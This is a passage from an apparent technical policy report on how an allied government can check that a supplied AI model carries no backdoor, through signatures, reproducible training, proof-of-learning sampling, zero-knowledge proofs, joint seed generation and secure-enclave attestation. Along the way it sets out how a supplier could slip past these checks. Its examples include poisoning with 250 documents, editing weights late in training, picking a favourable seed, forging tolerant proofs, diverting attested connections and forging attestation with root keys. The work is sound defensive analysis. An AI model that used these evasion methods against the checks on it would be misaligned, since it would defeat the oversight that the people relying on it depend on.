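Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, under Section 1513 of the annual defence policy law enacted on 18 December 2025 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must cover supply-chain risks and tampering (ARI, *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*). The Pentagon must then build it into its procurement rules and CMMC, its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors (Ferraro, *CMMC for AI*). But on 13 July 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself,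 suspended the second phase of CMMC and began a review of the whole scheme. The law still applies, but it is less clear when it will affect contractors. An ally would benefit only if the Pentagon or the supplier shared the resulting records.

### Which planters this helps against

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. It is not evidence that the signer was honest or that the training data were clean, so how much it helps depends on who might have planted the backdoor.

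A signature does nothing against an outsider who poisons web text, but records of the training data can help later. If researchers discover poison in a particular web archive, an ally with a detailed record can check whether its model was trained on that archive and, if so, stop using the model while it investigates. This works only if the supplier recorded its sources precisely, and Friedman and Leiserson note that very large datasets are difficult to hash. A signature is very good at stopping an outsider who instead tries to replace the finished file.

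Whether signatures and records of origin can expose an insider's tampering depends on which stage she works on. If she changes the weights after the release team has signed them, the ally's check will fail. If she slips poisoned examples into the data between collection and training, the hashes won't match, provided the training platform writes the record and she can't edit it. But if her job is to choose the fine-tuning data, she can include the poisoned examples from the start, and they will be recorded accurately as approved data. The record would then help investigators identify her, which may deter some insiders. The supplier can also require a second person to review and sign each step.

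A supplier state would sign a backdoored model just as it would a clean one, so a valid signature shouldn't reassure the ally about the state itself. But if the ally later finds a trigger, the signature proves that the supplier released exactly those weights, so the supplier can't disown them or claim that the ally tampered with them. Allies can also compare the hashes of the files they received. If Australia, Britain and Canada all have the same hash, the supplier can't have given one of them a special version. They should compare the log's root hash too, in case the supplier is showing each of them a different log. The shared file could still contain a trigger aimed at one country, such as the name of a naval base, but every ally would then have a copy of the backdoor and might find it.

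## Repeating or proving the training run

A supplier can leave 250 poisoned documents out of its signed training records and still hand over a chain of valid hashes. The most direct way to catch this is to train the model again. This works if training is reproducible, meaning that the same data, code and random seeds (the starting values for a computer's random choices) always give the same weights, bit for bit. The ally can retrain the model from the declared inputs and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the model it received. If the hashes match, the declared inputs produce exactly these weights. An undeclared document would almost certainly have changed the hash.

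The ally needs the data and the code for this, so it needs arrangement A. The supplier also has to plan for it before training starts, because ordinary training rarely gives the same weights twice.

### Why honest reruns differ

Computers store a model's weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, a common format with about 16 digits, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1, but 10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) gives 0 because the format cannot store −10^16 + 1 exactly and the computer rounds it to −10^16.

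An AI chip splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and adds their subtotals. Different types of chip split the sum differently, so they round differently. Each difference is tiny, but every training step starts from the result of the one before, so the differences grow. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) ran the same training on three types of NVIDIA chip, and the weights diverged even with the same software, the same seed and the setting that is supposed to make results repeatable. Two models trained this way can be equally accurate overall but disagree on many individual inputs.

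*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes of differing results between chips besides the order of addition. Some chips multiply and add in one instruction, which rounds once, while others use two instructions and round twice. Apple's graphics chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but NVIDIA's do not by default. Each manufacturer's random number generator also turns the same seed into a different sequence.

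A finished model can also give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to the server, which processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using it. A different batch size changes the order of the sums. The chips themselves are consistent, and one that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets the same bits every time. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer matters and got identical answers in 1,000 runs of a model with 235 billion weights. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the slowdown was about 61.5% on a model with eight billion weights, and another team later cut it to about 34%.

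This matters for training too, because in reinforcement learning the model writes answers and then learns from their scores. If one token of an answer comes out differently in the rerun, the rest of the answer may change, and the model learns from a different text. The team that reduced the slowdown has also made reinforcement learning fully reproducible, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) describes how to get matching bits even when the work is divided differently among chips.

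### Matching to the last bit

Srivastava and colleagues let each party use its own type of chip. The supplier calculates at a higher precision than the model needs and rounds the result after each operation, which removes most of the differences between the chips' results. Two chips can still disagree when their results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If they round to whole numbers, for example, a chip that gets 2.4999 rounds to 2, while one that gets 2.5001 rounds to 3. The supplier therefore logs which way it rounded in these close cases, and the ally copies those choices.

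This method produced identical weights on all three types of chip for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million. The log gives a dishonest supplier a little room to cheat, because the ally copies the choices recorded in it. The ally should reject any logged choice where its own result was not close to a boundary.

If the final hashes differ, the two sides can quickly find the first training step on which they disagree. Both save hashes of the weights throughout training. They compare the hashes from the halfway point, and if those match, the disagreement must have begun in the second half. They then repeat the comparison at the midpoint of the half where it began, and continue until one step remains. For a run of 80,000 steps, 17 comparisons are enough. A judge, such as a third ally, then needs to repeat only that step to see who is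 wrong. This protects the supplier from a false accusation as well as the ally from a false training record.

The other approach is to make every chip do its arithmetic in the same order. Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of computers whose owners don't trust each other, wrote a library called RepOps to do this. When *Verde* described the library in February 2025, it worked only on a single chip, and on some machines it added about 300% to the time needed to train a small language model.

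In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn published OPEN-1B, which seems to be the largest language model yet trained so that outsiders can replay any step bit for bit on different hardware. The team trained its 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips for about a month. Gensyn released the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The team had to restart the run several times because of engineering problems, and used the repeated steps to check that the hashes still matched.

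Ordinary software using all 48 chips would have trained the same design about five times as fast, even before counting the roughly six seconds spent hashing the model after each step. Gensyn could train on only a tenth as many tokens as a comparable open model, OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averages 25.4 on a set of standard benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo. A supplier competing to build the world's best model would be unlikely to accept such a handicap.

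Two governments may be able to reproduce a training run with less overhead than Gensyn's method requires. Gensyn wants anyone with a laptop to be able to check its work, whereas allies can agree to use the same chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that a finished model gives identical results as long as the type of chip, the software, the compression format and the way the chips share the work stay the same. Training involves more calculations than running a model, and some are harder to repeat, but the same approach should make it reproducible with much less overhead. The number of chips need not match for both runs to use the same data batches. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a tool that keeps the batches identical however many chips a model trains on. However, if both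 governments use the same equipment, a flaw in the chips or the software would affect both runs, and the hashes would still match.

An ally should also be careful about whose software it uses for the rerun. Donaghy and colleagues call the RepOps library proprietary. If the supplier chose the library and somebody had tampered with it, the ally would repeat the tampering in its rerun.

### When a rerun is only close

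Most open models can't be reproduced exactly, but engineers can get close. Google's engineers retrained Olmo 3 7B, a seven-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, using the institute's published data, code and settings, but on Google's own chips instead of the GPUs the institute used. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) report that the new model matched the original on tests it had not seen in training.

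That is good evidence that the published recipe is broadly the real one, but like any ordinary test score, it is very weak evidence about backdoors. Comparing the weights doesn't help either, because two untampered runs on different chips end with different numbers throughout the file, so a few edited neurons would not stand out.

But an ally that has repeated the training run could more simply use its own copy of the model. Anything the supplier did outside the declared data and code is missing from that copy, so the ally no longer needs to prove anything about the original. A defence ministry could afford this for an open model with seven billion weights, but for a frontier model it would have to pay for the whole training run again, and avoiding that expense is much of the reason to get a model from an ally.

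### Rerunning a sample

The ally can save most of the cost by rerunning only parts of the training, chosen at random. This is the idea behind proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. With exact reproducibility, it would work like this:

1. During training, the supplier saves the complete state of the run at regular intervals. When training ends, it gives the ally the hash of every saved state.
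2. The ally then picks some of the segments between saved states at random.
3. For each one, the supplier hands over the state at the start and the data used in that segment.
4. The ally reruns the segment and checks that its result has the same hash as the next saved state.

The order matters because a supplier that knew in advance which segments the ally would pick could make sure those were clean. Each segment must also start exactly where the last one ended, so the supplier can't secretly swap the weights between segments.

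The ally also saves time, because it can rerun many segments at once. At the speed Gensyn measured, one H100 chip would need about 15 minutes for a typical step of OPEN-1B, about a day for the 100 steps between two saved checkpoints, and more than two years for the whole run. With 900 chips, the ally could rerun everything in about a day, though the total amount of computing would be the same.

Storage could become a problem. Each saved state includes the weights and two running averages that the training method keeps for each weight. In OPEN-1B's format, this takes ten bytes per weight, or 16 gigabytes for each of its saved states. A saved state for a model with a trillion weights would take ten terabytes, so a supplier that kept 1,000 of them would need ten petabytes.

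How many segments should the ally rerun? If the supplier tampered with a share f of them, and the ally reruns n at random from a very long run, then:

P(catching it) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the supplier altered 1% of the segments, rerunning 298 gives the ally about a 95% chance of hitting at least one altered segment, and 298 segments could be a tiny part of the run. Rarer tampering takes many more reruns to catch. If ten segments are altered in a run of 10,000, the ally has to rerun about 2,600 for the same 95% chance. If only one is altered, the chance of catching it equals the share of segments rerun, so the ally has to rerun 9,500, which is almost as much work as rerunning them all.

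Backdoors are at the bad end of this range. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to implant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the 4.7 million in a typical OPEN-1B training step. A model may not learn a lasting backdoor from a single step early in training, but a supplier could still confine the poison to a small part of the run. It could also edit the weights directly, which requires no training and alters only one segment.

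An edit near the end of training suits an attacker best, because little training remains to weaken it. The ally should therefore always rerun the last segments of pre-training and sample the rest at random. It should also rerun all the fine-tuning, which usually takes far less computing than pre-training. This would catch any tampering by an insider who worked only on fine-tuning, as long as the declared data were clean, and would take a small fraction of the computing needed for a full rerun.

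### Cheating a tolerant check

The original proof-of-learning scheme did not have exact reproducibility, so the verifier reran a segment of the training and accepted it if the resulting weights were close enough to the supplier's. Several teams soon showed that a supplier could pass this check without training the model as claimed, by faking a series of saved states in which a rerun from each state lands within the permitted distance of the next. A wider tolerance makes forgery easier, but a narrow one rejects honest suppliers whose chips round differently.

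Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to verify the data instead. A model tends to do unusually well on text it has just been trained on, and the effect fades as training continues. If the supplier says the model saw certain documents just before a saved state, the verifier can check whether the model does better on them than on similar documents from other parts of the data. The test resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning. Srivastava and colleagues note that the test works only for supervised learning, in which the right answers come with the data, and that the temporary effect it relies on may not always occur.

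Both methods are better at catching large false claims about training data than small ones. A supplier that claimed to have trained only on licensed books but had used much of the internet would probably fail. The effect of a few hundred extra documents could easily fall within the tolerance and go undetected, which Donaghy and colleagues give as a reason for requiring a bit-for-bit match. For an ally worried about backdoors, this kind of evidence is mostly useful as a check on the supplier's general honesty.

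### Proving the training without showing the data

All of these checks require the supplier to show the ally at least some of its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid that, because it is a cryptographic method that lets the supplier prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement would be that a certain algorithm, applied to data with a given hash, produced weights with another given hash. The supplier has to do a great deal of extra computation to build the proof, but the ally can check it in a moment. If the statement is false, the supplier has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. This would suit arrangement B, where the ally has the weights but not the data.

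The difficulty is the cost of building the proof. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collected figures for earlier systems:

| Model | Weights | Time to build the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation | 30 seconds |
| Logistic regression with a privacy guarantee | 41,000 | 100 hours | 100 hours, with the checker online throughout |
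| MobileNet v2, an image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per training step | 0.006 seconds |
| VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per training step | 0.13 seconds |

At 15 minutes a step, proving the training of a ten-million-weight model for as many steps as OPEN-1B took would need more than two years of machine time. If proving time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, a model the size of OPEN-1B would need about 360 years. The actual time would be much higher, because each OPEN-1B step also uses far more data. Faster methods and many machines working in parallel would help, but proving the pre-training of a frontier model is still far from feasible.

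Fine-tuning is more promising. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proofs for training that changes only a small set of added weights, as LoRA does. Each step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, depending on how many weights were added. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take two to four days. The final proof was about four megabytes, and a laptop could check it in less than a fifth of a second. If the ally already trusted the base model, a proof like this could show that the supplier had changed it only through the declared fine-tuning.

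Liang and colleagues avoid the heavy computation of proving a training run by proving a model's test score instead. The supplier commits to a model by sending a kind of fingerprint of its weights. The ally then chooses some test questions, and the supplier proves what score that model gets on them. The proof covers running the model once and does not cover its training. The researchers add up measurements of the main components to estimate times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion.

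An ally could use this to check that a model it can't see performs as advertised, and that the supplier didn't prepare a special version for the test. It is unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless the questions happen to include the trigger, and the supplier sees every question.

### A perfect rerun of poisoned data

Even if the supplier did everything right, the model could contain a backdoor if the declared data included 250 poisoned documents. An ally that reran every step would reproduce the backdoor exactly, and the hashes would match. Donaghy and colleagues claim only that their audit can detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data. OPEN-1B's data consist of 332 million documents, with about 80% of the tokens from the web, and the team relied mostly on the filters that the original collectors had applied. If an outsider had poisoned those collections, every audit of OPEN-1B would still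 succeed.

A rerun does make the problem easier, though, because the ally then knows that any backdoor must come from the data, the code or the random choices, and it has all of them. People can read text and code, which they can't do with weights.

An ally that can repeat the training can also change it to test a suspicion. If inspectors distrust one source of fine-tuning data, they can leave it out, train again and see whether the suspicious behaviour goes away. They should read the training code as carefully as the data, since a few lines that treat certain examples differently could plant a backdoor even if no documents are poisoned.

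Zero-knowledge proofs have a disadvantage here because they hide the training data, which the ally needs to inspect. The supplier could in principle also prove facts about the hidden data, such as that no document contains a certain phrase. But the ally would have to know which phrase to ask about, and it could then just try that phrase on the model.

### Who chooses the random numbers

The random seed is also an input to training, and the supplier normally picks it. It determines the starting weights and the order in which the model sees its data. OPEN-1B used the seed 42, which looks innocent because programmers often pick it as a joke. A rerun uses the same seed and gets the same weights, so it can't show whether the supplier tried other seeds first and had a reason for preferring the one it chose.

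A supplier could fine-tune a target recogniser 1,000 times on clean data, each time with a different seed. The versions would be equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. The supplier could then test them all on pictures of its own vehicles and deliver the one that most often overlooks them. The data would contain no poison, the code would have no faults, and a rerun would match the delivered model exactly. It is unclear how much an attacker could gain this way. Repeating pre-training 1,000 times would be prohibitively expensive, but a government could afford 1,000 fine-tuning runs. The danger has been proven for one method, random Fourier features, where a supplier can hide an undetectable backdoor in the random numbers used for training.

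Cryptographers have long argued about this kind of freedom. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures. Each curve is defined by an equation, and a standard has to fix the numbers in the equation so that everyone's software works together. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA supplied a seed for each curve without explanation. Anyone could hash the seed and confirm that it produced the numbers in the standard.

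The hash was supposed to show that nobody had designed the curve to be weak, since nobody can choose a hash's output. But whoever picks the seed can try as many as they like. If the NSA had known of a secret weakness that affected one curve in a million, it could have hashed a few million seeds and published one that gave a weak curve. Everyone who checked the seed would still have found that it produced the published curve.

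Cryptographers told a story that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had hashed a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgotten the wording. People tried for years to guess it. In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers, using the company's Claude model, found that the seeds instead came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started with the time on the computer's clock. For P-256, one of the curves in the standard, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd that the generator produced.

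Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer who had offered a bounty for the solution, wrote his own program and got the same seeds. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, also calculates how much freedom the NSA could have had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, each a possible starting time. He allows for a choice among the first 16 suitable curves from each starting time, because about half of the suitable seeds never appeared in the standard and nobody knows why. That makes about a billion possibilities, or 30 bits of freedom. Critics had described an attack that would have needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many possibilities. Valsorda concludes that 30 bits would have been too few to plant that kind of backdoor.

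So the NSA was probably honest about the curves, yet it was under suspicion for more than 25 years. Most specialists trusted the curves, but the doubts damaged confidence in a sound standard, and the one explanation people remembered turned out to be wrong. Even an AI supplier with nothing to hide has good reason to avoid the same trouble.

### Generating the seed together

Two governments can easily remove the problem by generating the seed together. Each picks a long random number in secret and sends the other its hash. Once both have received the hashes, they reveal the numbers, check them against the hashes and combine them, for example by hashing the two together. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is unpredictable as long as at least one of them chose honestly. The ally contributes its own number, so it doesn't have to trust the supplier's.

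Whichever side reveals second learns the result first and can back out if it dislikes the result, perhaps blaming a technical fault. The two sides should agree in advance to count a refusal as a failed inspection, or at least to record every abandoned attempt.

The supplier also has to commit to the data, the code and the settings before the seed exists. Otherwise, it can adjust one of them after seeing the seed to influence the random choices made in training. OPEN-1B's software, for example, derives the order of the documents from the seed and the name of each data source. Renaming a source from "web" to "web1" would shuffle its documents differently. A supplier that already knew the seed could try thousands of names and choose one that produced the order it wanted, and the name would not look suspicious to an auditor.

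Restarts also need a rule. When a large training run goes wrong, engineers sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different data or settings, which gives the supplier another choice. The OPEN-1B team had a fixed rule for one common problem: when the adjustments to the weights became too large, the software skipped five steps, which happened twice in the run. A supplier and its ally could write down similar rules before training and generate a new joint seed whenever something happens that the rules don't cover.

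None of this can be done for a model that already exists. Its supplier can only explain where the seeds came from, as the NSA could have done in 2000. The ally can then judge whether, given that explanation, the supplier still had enough freedom in choosing the seeds to be a concern.

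## Secure enclaves and remote attestation

Under arrangement C, the ally can't hash the weights or repeat their training, and the supplier could let inspectors examine one model and then serve another.

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that even the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. With remote attestation, the processor signs a report of what the enclave has loaded, and a distant party can check the signature. Early enclaves had too little memory for a language model. Newer ones from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

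### From start-up to signed report

Suppose a supplier runs a model in an enclave and an allied ministry wants proof of what is running. The exchange could go like this:

1. The supplier's server starts the enclave from a disk image that contains an operating system and the program that runs the model.
2. The processor hashes the image as it loads. The result is called the measurement. The processor also encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the server's own operating system never receives.
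3. The program generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the enclave. It then loads the weights and hashes them.
4. The ministry sends a random number. The program requests a report containing the measurement, the public key, the hash of the weights and the random number, which shows that the report is new.
5. The processor signs the report with its attestation key, which comes from a secret built into the chip.
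6. The ministry checks the report, then encrypts its prompts so that only the enclave's private key can open them.

The ministry checks the signature by following a chain of certificates. The first certifies the attestation key, the next certifies the key that signed the first certificate, and the chain ends at the chip maker's root key, whose public half the ministry already has.

The ministry also has to know which measurement to expect. If it has the program's source code, it can build the disk image itself and calculate the measurement. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, lists a free tool for this. The ministry should also read the code, because the processor measures only the starting image. The program itself supplies the hash of the weights, so it could be written to hash one model and run another.

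### Adding the GPUs

Large models do most of their calculations on GPUs, so an enclave on the main processor isn't enough. NVIDIA introduced protected GPUs with its Hopper generation, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists support on the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. On Hopper and Blackwell, the GPU works with an enclave on an Intel or AMD processor.

NVIDIA has published few details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the startup process from patents, the open parts of the software and intercepted messages to an H100, a Hopper chip. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, small security processors check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware (the GPU's built-in software) before running it. The GPU then derives its attestation key from its secret key and the firmware's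 measurements.

The GPU and the enclave encrypt the data that passes between them with session keys they agree on, because the server's operator could tap the connection. A firewall also hides the GPU's control registers, the addresses through which the server would normally manage it. Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly four million addresses and found that 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and the team wants NVIDIA to explain what those addresses are for.

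Before the enclave uses the GPU, a program inside the enclave checks five certificates, from the attestation key's certificate up to NVIDIA's root. The program uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the others. The GPU then sends a signed report with 64 measurement records, and the program compares them with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver.

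The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings but not the AI model, so an ally also needs the processor's report. Intel (2026) describes a service that checks both reports in one step.

The protected system has grown with each GPU generation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) reports that on Hopper servers with eight GPUs, data passes between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic for up to eight GPUs in one enclave. For its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA advertises protection across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

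### What the protection costs

A supplier might refuse to use enclaves if they slowed its service badly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on one server with the protection on and off. They work for a confidential-computing company, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests of NVIDIA's own products. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), from the University of Murcia and IBM, tested a harder case in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, in which one GPU has to keep swapping different models in and out of memory.

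| Test | Hardware | Work lost to the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts, well configured (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 (Blackwell) | 1–3% |
| Answering prompts, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 | 10–13% |
| Answering prompts, 397 billion weights (NVIDIA) | B300 (Blackwell) | 1.0–7.5% |
| Swapping between models (Martínez Ibarra and colleagues) | H100 (Hopper) | About 31–41% |

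With the protection on, the GPU calculates as fast as before, but communicating with it takes longer. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one instruction took about 3.5 microseconds without the protection and 15.7 with it. Their test program sent 181 instructions for each step of text generation, and the protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the instructions into one package, the slowdown fell to 4%. A supplier that refuses to use the protection, citing a 40% loss, may only need to configure its software better.

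### Tying the hosted model to the examined one

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Cambridge, describes a way to connect a model's inspection with its later use. An enclave tests the model and publishes a signed statement linking the result to the hash of the weights. When a user later connects to the hosted model, another enclave hashes the weights again and stops if they differ from the tested ones. If they match, it signs every answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the test result.

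An ally could keep these signed answers. If one turned out to be harmful, the ally could prove which model produced it, and the supplier could hardly blame a different version. Each session also starts in a fresh enclave with empty memory, so no traces of earlier prompts carry over.

The attested program should include everything that can change an answer. From a hash of the weights alone, for example, an ally could not tell whether it was using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The measured image also needs to include any filters, standing instructions and rules for passing requests to another model.

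NVIDIA has also published a design for running a closed model on the customer's own premises. The supplier sends the weights encrypted, and a separate service releases the decryption key only after checking the enclave's report. The customer controls the inputs, where the answers go and what the system logs. The supplier sees neither prompts nor answers, so an ally could give the model classified documents. This design falls between arrangements B and C. The ally has the machine and the encrypted file, but its inspectors can't read the weights. A supplier that controlled the key service could still impose a cut-off like the one in June 2026 by refusing to release the key the next time the system started.

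A contract that requires only "confidential computing" might not protect the ally. One arrangement in NVIDIA's documentation, meant for AI companies that rent dedicated machines, protects the company's weights by preventing the data centre's owner from seeing inside. But the company's own administrators remain trusted, so the ally is still exposed to the company.

### Testing without showing the model or the questions

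An enclave can also run a test when neither side will show the other its secrets. In a protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, the supplier encrypts its model and the inspector encrypts her test program and inputs, each with a public key from the enclave. Both sides first check the enclave's report to confirm that the enclave is running the agreed software. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test in a sandbox (an isolated space within the enclave), and releases a single combined result. Arms-control inspectors call this kind of device an information barrier.

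Limiting the output protects the weights even if the supplier can't read the test program. A pass or fail reveals at most one bit of information per run, and a score from 0 to 1,000 reveals about ten. The weights of a small 14-gigabyte model contain 112 billion bits, so a hostile test program would need about 11 billion runs to leak them, even at ten bits per run. However, a bare "fail" doesn't include the trigger, which the ally would need to convince the supplier that the backdoor exists.

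The prototype tested Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud service. The enclave couldn't use a GPU and had little memory, so the team compressed the model to four bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks and compared the results with an uncompressed copy on an ordinary GPU:

| | Enclave, four processor cores | GPU without an enclave |
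|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

By these figures the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that matches its figures for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the cost came from not using a GPU. Compression and a shorter limit on the length of text the model could process probably explain much of the lower score.

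The prototype is too slow for a serious backdoor search. Trying every single-token trigger takes about 7.5 million short runs. At 20 tokens per run, one copy of the prototype would need more than two and a half years, compared with about nine days for the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use. The later measurements suggest that it could cost much less, and Asad and Grunseid have run a model with 229 billion weights on protected B200s with a performance loss of about 3% or less.

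The most useful consequence for detecting backdoors is that the test program could read the weights as well as query the model. An ally under arrangement C could then run the white-box detectors that normally require arrangement B, without the supplier handing over its weights or learning which detectors the ally has. The ally should still limit the number of attempts, so that the supplier can't keep submitting versions until a backdoored one passes.

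### Recording a training run

Schnabl and colleagues also use an enclave to document changes to a model. The enclave loads the full model, compresses it, and signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions. The ally then knows that the compressed file came from the approved model without repeating the compression, which often doesn't reproduce the file exactly. The researchers suggest that the same method could document fine-tuning.

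To record a whole training run, the enclave would hash the data, code, settings and random seed, train the model, and sign those hashes together with the hash of the finished weights. The supplier could keep its data secret and would not have to make the training reproducible. The 10–13% loss that Asad and Grunseid measured on models with about 41 and 43 billion weights is small compared with the roughly fivefold slowdown that Gensyn accepted to make OPEN-1B reproducible on any chip. The enclave could also run the ally's own filters over the hidden training data and report the results.

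Fine-tuning inside an enclave on a single server looks feasible now. Pre-training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs in many servers, and their enclaves would all have to check one another's attestation reports and encrypt the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, but they expect it to be harder to protect. An attested training record would not reveal whether the declared data was poisoned, and neither would rerunning the training.

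### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation shows which file an enclave has loaded, but not whether that file is benign. Like a signature, a valid report is useful only if there is some other reason to trust that particular file, such as an inspection.

The ally must also be sure it is talking to the enclave whose report it checked. Otherwise, a ministry could check a valid report and then send its intelligence files to another machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attacker can divert an attested connection to a compromised machine without the user noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The attack affected real systems, including the one Meta uses for private AI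 processing in WhatsApp.

The server's operator may also learn something about the data without breaking into the enclave. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host inferred sensitive information by watching how a protected machine used shared parts of the processor. Intel says careful programming inside the enclave can prevent this. If the ally runs secret tests on the supplier's server, its programmers would have to write the test software with that care. Gu and colleagues also found that some information about the commands sent to an H100 GPU crossed the connection unencrypted, and they reported this to NVIDIA.

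In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract an enclave's secrets and undermine attestation on several makers' platforms. Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its enclaves are still not designed to resist this type of physical attack. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigation. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records that the company did release fixes in December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access, although it considered that flaw out of scope too.

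NVIDIA set a more ambitious goal, which Nertney and Mandakolathur describe as including protection against "basic physical attacks" and excluding only sophisticated ones. But the CPUs in Hopper and Blackwell systems come from Intel or AMD, so NVIDIA can't meet that goal alone. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a real fix requires new memory-encryption hardware, and considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

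These exclusions are reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud company, since the bank's likely attackers can't get into the building. Under arrangement C, however, the supplier owns the building, so the makers' promises don't cover the party the ally wants to check. If the machine is in the ally's building, the ally doesn't have to worry that the supplier will open it, but the supplier has to worry that the ally will open it to copy the weights.

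### Who holds the root keys

Even a flawless enclave is only as trustworthy as its maker's root key. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Amazon, whose hardware the Cambridge prototype used, are all American. Arm, a British company, has designed a similar system, but Sakurai had to test it in an emulator because no production hardware was available. Some company would still have to hold the root key for a chip based on Arm's design.

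A state that controlled a root key could certify an attestation key kept on an ordinary computer, then use that key to sign convincing reports for an enclave that doesn't exist. Sakurai notes that a chip's maker knows either the chip's attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it, so the state might not even need the root key. There is no evidence that any government has done this. But an ally that doubts the American state and uses American chips to check an American model must still trust the chips' American maker.

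Shifting trust from the AI company to the chip maker can still be worthwhile. An insider at the AI company can't sign a false attestation report without the chip maker's help or access to the hardware. Even the supplier state would have to involve a second company, which sells the same chips worldwide and would lose a great deal if the forgery were discovered.

The ally also depends on the makers' continued cooperation. NVIDIA, for example, runs the services that supply reference values and report revoked certificates. If a government ordered NVIDIA to stop serving foreigners, an ally might keep its machines but be unable to check them properly. The ally could save copies of the reference values for its current firmware, but it would not learn which certificates NVIDIA revoked after the cutoff.

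### Several makers, joint guards and opened chips

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each step on enclaves from several makers, so that each side can later choose which report to believe. This makes a false result harder to produce but also gives attackers more places to steal secrets. If two systems each had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, there would be a 0.25% chance that both were compromised, but an almost 10% chance that at least one could leak the weights or test inputs.

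Intel and AMD are both American companies, so their enclaves are not independent of each other if the ally suspects the American government. Servers with Intel and AMD processors may also contain the same NVIDIA GPUs, and a flaw in those GPUs would affect both. Using enclaves from two makers would be much more convincing if one enclave and its accelerator were made in a country the ally trusts.

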